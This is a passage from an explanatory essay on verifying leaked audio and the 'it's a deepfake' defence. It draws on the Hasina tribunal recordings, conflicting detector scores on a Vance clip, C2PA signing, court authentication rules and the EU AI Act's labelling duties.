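Bergman set out that argument in Prothom Alo's *Was Joy right to claim that Hasina did not instruct lethal force*. Hasina and Taposh mostly discuss arson and attacks on buildings before she mentions lethal weapons, and just afterwards she says she had held back until then for the students' safety. From the recording alone, her order could be read as applying only to violent attackers. But the police chief, Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, testified that on the same day the home minister passed on her instruction to use lethal weapons to suppress the protests, and the number of deaths then rose steeply. Mamun had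 pleaded guilty and become a state witness, and he received five years in prison while the other two defendants received death sentences. So he had a motive to help the prosecution, though he could not have invented the deaths.

The tribunal read another call with less care. On 14 July Hasina told the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University that she had hanged "Razakars", a term for collaborators in the 1971 war, and would do the same to the protesters. She ended with a Bengali phrase that can mean "I have told them" or "I have already ordered". According to Prothom Alo's *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*, the judges found it "crystal clear" that she had ordered killings, although the translation in their own transcript was "I have told you". Bergman argued that she was venting about executions after a trial, and that her only clear order was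 about removing students from the university.

In an interview that Haq (2025) published as *How Digital Evidence Proved the July Uprising War-Crimes Case*, Zoha said that investigators never relied on a single clip to incriminate anyone. Yet Bergman found that the 14 July call was the only direct evidence of an order to kill before 18 July. A laboratory can establish that a recording is genuine, but judges may then trust their own interpretation of it too much. Hossain's unsupported claim about AI did nothing to prevent this, and may have made it easier by drawing attention to whether the recording was genuine instead of what it meant.

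### When detectors disagree

Police and newsrooms spent weeks on the Hasina call. Most disputed clips get much less attention, and the first check is often an automated detector.

In March 2025 a muffled recording spread on TikTok and X in which a voice, apparently that of the American vice-president, JD Vance, complained that Elon Musk was "making us look bad". Vance called the clip a fake and threatened a defamation claim unless the person who had posted it on X deleted it. The results in the table come from two fact-checks, *Fact check* (2025) by DW, the German public broadcaster, and *Why you should be skeptical of that ‘leaked’ audio of JD Vance* by Abels (2025).

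| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| University at Buffalo platform, several tools | 90–100% likely to be fake |
| Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute | 81% likely to be fake |
| Hiya, a browser extension | 47% likely to be AI-generated |
| Northwestern University, 20 algorithms | "Likely fake": seven gave a higher probability, 13 a lower one |

A supporter of Vance could have quoted the first result and an opponent the third. Developers train each tool on different examples, and Nicolas Müller of Fraunhofer AISEC said that detectors often perform poorly on types of fake that are new to them. The percentages are also not true probabilities. Dashti warns that a score depends on the file, the software version and the threshold the developers chose, so a score of 81% from one tool may not mean the same as 81% from another.

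Poor sound makes these problems worse. V. S. Subrahmanian, the computer scientist who ran the Northwestern test, said that people had previously used background noise to confuse detectors. Some accounts on X appear to have added more distortion to the Vance clip when they shared it. But as with the first Tamil Nadu clip, noise is not clear evidence that a recording is fake.

The fact-checkers judged the clip probably fake, and they relied on more than the detector scores. Hany Farid thought its rhythm and intonation did not match Vance's. Nobody had explained where or when the recording was made, and one of the earliest copies misspelled Vance's name as "Vence". Without a source, the clip would have deserved little trust even if every detector had rated it genuine.

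### How far to trust a score

A detector's error rate on clear speech is a poor guide to its value for a leaked telephone call. Suppose it flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings when the sound is good. A fake is then 18 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine recording, so a flag is strong evidence that a recording is fake. If it flags 70% of fakes and 35% of genuine recordings when the sound is bad, a fake is only twice as likely to be flagged, and a flag is much weaker evidence. These rates are invented, and there is little public data on how the newest detectors handle leaked calls.

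Older tests suggest the drop can be large. Chandra and colleagues built a test set, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from real and fake media that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source audio detectors did 48% worse on it than on earlier test sets, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better. Detectors and generators have both changed since then, so the figure is more a warning about laboratory scores than an estimate of today's error rate.

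The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) reached a similar view from practice, in a report on how to judge detection tools. The tools did very well on a video of one person speaking straight to the camera with no background noise. Most files are not like this, and the tools are less effective when the quality is poor, the file has been manipulated in several ways, or the language is less common. Experts who worked with WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the service that tested the Tamil Nadu clips, could not reach a conclusion on a leaked conversation between prominent Nigerians. The force's cases are weak evidence of how often people falsely call genuine recordings AI, because journalists presumably send it the files they could not judge themselves.

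In December 2025, WITNESS staff members Wojciak and anlen wrote in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that detection was still falling behind. They listed "leaked conversations" from the elections in Bolivia and Iraq among that year's fakes.

### Evidence from outside the file

Journalists can avoid relying on any one program. GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, described how one team checked recordings of phone calls by Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the former president of Tunisia. Four groups of experts used software to look for editing and cloning. A British audio specialist and a North African phonetician listened for unnatural sounds. The team also played the recordings to people who knew the speakers, including three of Ben Ali's top security officials and a voice imitator.

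Few newsrooms can afford forensic tests for every leak, and those tests examine only the recording. Investigators can often learn more by checking what the speaker mentions. If a minister asks for money, they can look for the payment, ask the bank for the account holder's name and compare the date with his diary. Finding the payment helps show the recording is genuine only if a forger could not have known about it. Payments are especially useful evidence because the sender, the recipient and at least one bank all keep records, and the minister can't alter them all.

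Zoha said that, as a rough rule, his team in the Bangladeshi case accepted a claim if at least three of four sources (victims, eyewitnesses, media reports and digital data) agreed. This rule works only if the sources are independent. A newspaper report based on an interview with the victim adds nothing to the victim's own account, and a witness who has heard the leaked call on the news may remember events in a way that fits it.

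For each device it copied, Zoha's team also computed a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. Matching hashes show that a file has stayed the same since investigators seized it but, as Dashti notes, not that it was authentic to begin with. Even a perfect chain of custody for the Hasina call would start at the NTMC in December 2024, five months after the conversation.

### Signed recordings and anonymous sources

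Provenance data could close part of that gap, because a phone or camera can sign a file when it creates it. Under the main standard, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the signature also shows whether anyone has tampered with the record of the file's origin and edits.

Dashti points out that a valid signature does not establish that the signer was honest or that the event happened as shown. A camera could sign genuine footage of a screen playing a deepfake, or of actors staging a bribe. Many phones also use AI to sharpen ordinary pictures, so a record that mentions AI does not always indicate deception.

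Signing is most useful to those who can safely be identified, such as a news agency filming a president on his plane. It is riskier for an anonymous source. Even if the signed record omits her name, the time, place and phone model may be enough to identify her if she recorded a minister's meeting that only six people attended. Google's Pixel 10 phone reduces the risk by signing each photograph with a key that it never uses again, so that nobody can link two pictures to one phone. But this does not protect her if the minister can work out from the content alone who was in the room.

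She could give the signed original to a newspaper, which would check it and publish a copy without the record, but this would not convince readers who distrust the newspaper. If she strips the signature before sending the file to anyone, even the newspaper has less evidence that the recording is genuine. Dashti argues that judges should normally treat a missing signature as neutral, especially for old files or material from war zones. Even if a court adopts that rule, a minister can still tell the public that a genuine recording would have been signed.

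### How courts treat the objection

Courts have an advantage over voters because they can make the person who objects to a recording explain why. Dashti's proposal for the International Criminal Court has three stages. First, the side offering a recording would show where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in more detail if the case depends on the recording. The other side would then have to give a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original, two versions that don't match or an invalid signature. Saying "deepfakes exist" or showing a screenshot of a detector's score would not be enough. The judges would order closer checks, such as expert evidence or disclosure of the original file, only after the other side had given a concrete reason. They would exclude the recording only in exceptional cases.

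One objection is that the court's statute protects defendants from having to rebut the charges. Dashti replies that defendants must already give notice if they plan to rely on an alibi, and this does not require them to prove their innocence. Giving a reason for suspicion is a similar duty. The comparison is reasonable as long as the reason is not expensive to find, so Dashti would ask less of defendants when the prosecution holds the original file. This is one scholar's proposal, and no chamber of the court has yet ruled on a fully argued AI objection.

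Hasina's trial shows how such a rule, which rewards specific objections, could protect only defendants whose lawyers know what to ask. The tribunal rejected Hossain's claim because he gave no grounds, much as Dashti's second stage would require, but he could have given several. Nobody knew who had leaked the call, the public version was probably a re-recording, and the police who had matched the voices answered to Hasina's successors. A capable lawyer could have used these facts to demand an outside test, which the recording would probably have passed.

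In American federal courts, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who knows the speaker's voice can be enough. That rule predates convincing voice clones. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has written a possible amendment on deepfakes, which it kept in reserve in 2025. Under the draft, a party alleging an AI forgery would have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

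It did publish another proposal, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. The rule mainly concerns evidence that is openly acknowledged to be software output, though it could apply to a detector's score. Under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027, so at the end of 2026 federal judges still apply the older test to a disputed recording.

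Judges can also make a false denial riskier. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued in 2023 that they could not vouch for recorded statements by Elon Musk because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made them. A false denial that may carry no penalty when made to reporters can be a crime when made under oath. But a sitting president is much harder to put under oath, and Hasina was in India, out of the court's reach.

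### What the EU's labels cover

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on synthetic media rather than on genuine recordings. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must say so. The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market longer to add the marks. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists the organisation's comments on the first draft of a code of practice for carrying out these duties.

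The duties do not cover people acting in a purely private capacity, and some police work is exempt. A satirical film needs only a discreet notice. More importantly for a leaked recording, nobody has to certify genuine material as genuine. A forger who wants to frame a minister can use an open model and leave out the label.

Labels might still affect deniability indirectly. If people come to expect them on AI clips, they may assume that an unlabelled recording is real. That would make it harder for a guilty minister to dismiss a genuine leak, but also for an innocent one to dismiss an unlabelled forgery.

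### Who runs the laboratory

All these methods work only if someone honest can examine the file. In Turkey the agency that declared Erdoğan's calls a montage answered to his government. In 2024 Hasina's police shot Abu Sayed, a student protester. A doctor who examined his body told Al Jazeera that the police made him change the post-mortem report five times to remove any mention of multiple bullet wounds. A government that can force changes to a medical report could presumably also make a laboratory declare a recording fake.

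After Hasina lost power, the same police force worked for an interim government that wanted India to extradite her. The police finding that the July call was genuine is believable mainly because Earshot, which did not answer to that government, reached the same conclusion. If the police laboratory had been the only one to test the call, her supporters would have had a good reason to doubt the result.

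Control of the court had also changed. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2025) notes that the tribunal repeatedly fell short of fair-trial standards while Hasina was in power. Critics also found serious faults after she left. Opinio Juris' *Accountability as Instrument* (2026) says that lawyers associated with her party faced physical intimidation, and that the court gave judgment within months of appointing her defence counsel. The UN human rights office called the verdict an important moment for victims but said it was "not privy to the conduct of this trial", according to the United Nations' *Bangladesh* (2025).

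Experts from abroad can help, as Priebe's group did in Macedonia, but only if the ruler lets them in, whether willingly or because he fears the consequences of refusing. Journalists can send copies of a leak to several foreign laboratories without his permission, but the laboratories will usually lack the original device, the telephone records and the witnesses, which the police can seize. The people who know a ruler's voice best tend to depend on him while he is in office. The reporters who checked Ben Ali's calls could play them to his former security chiefs because he had already lost power.

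Hasina does not seem to have worried about being recorded. The chief prosecutor told Al Jazeera that when people warned her not to discuss something by phone, she said she knew about the recording and it was no problem. She was probably right while she governed. The NTMC had a recording of her 18 July call that same night, but the public did not hear it until seven months after she had fled.
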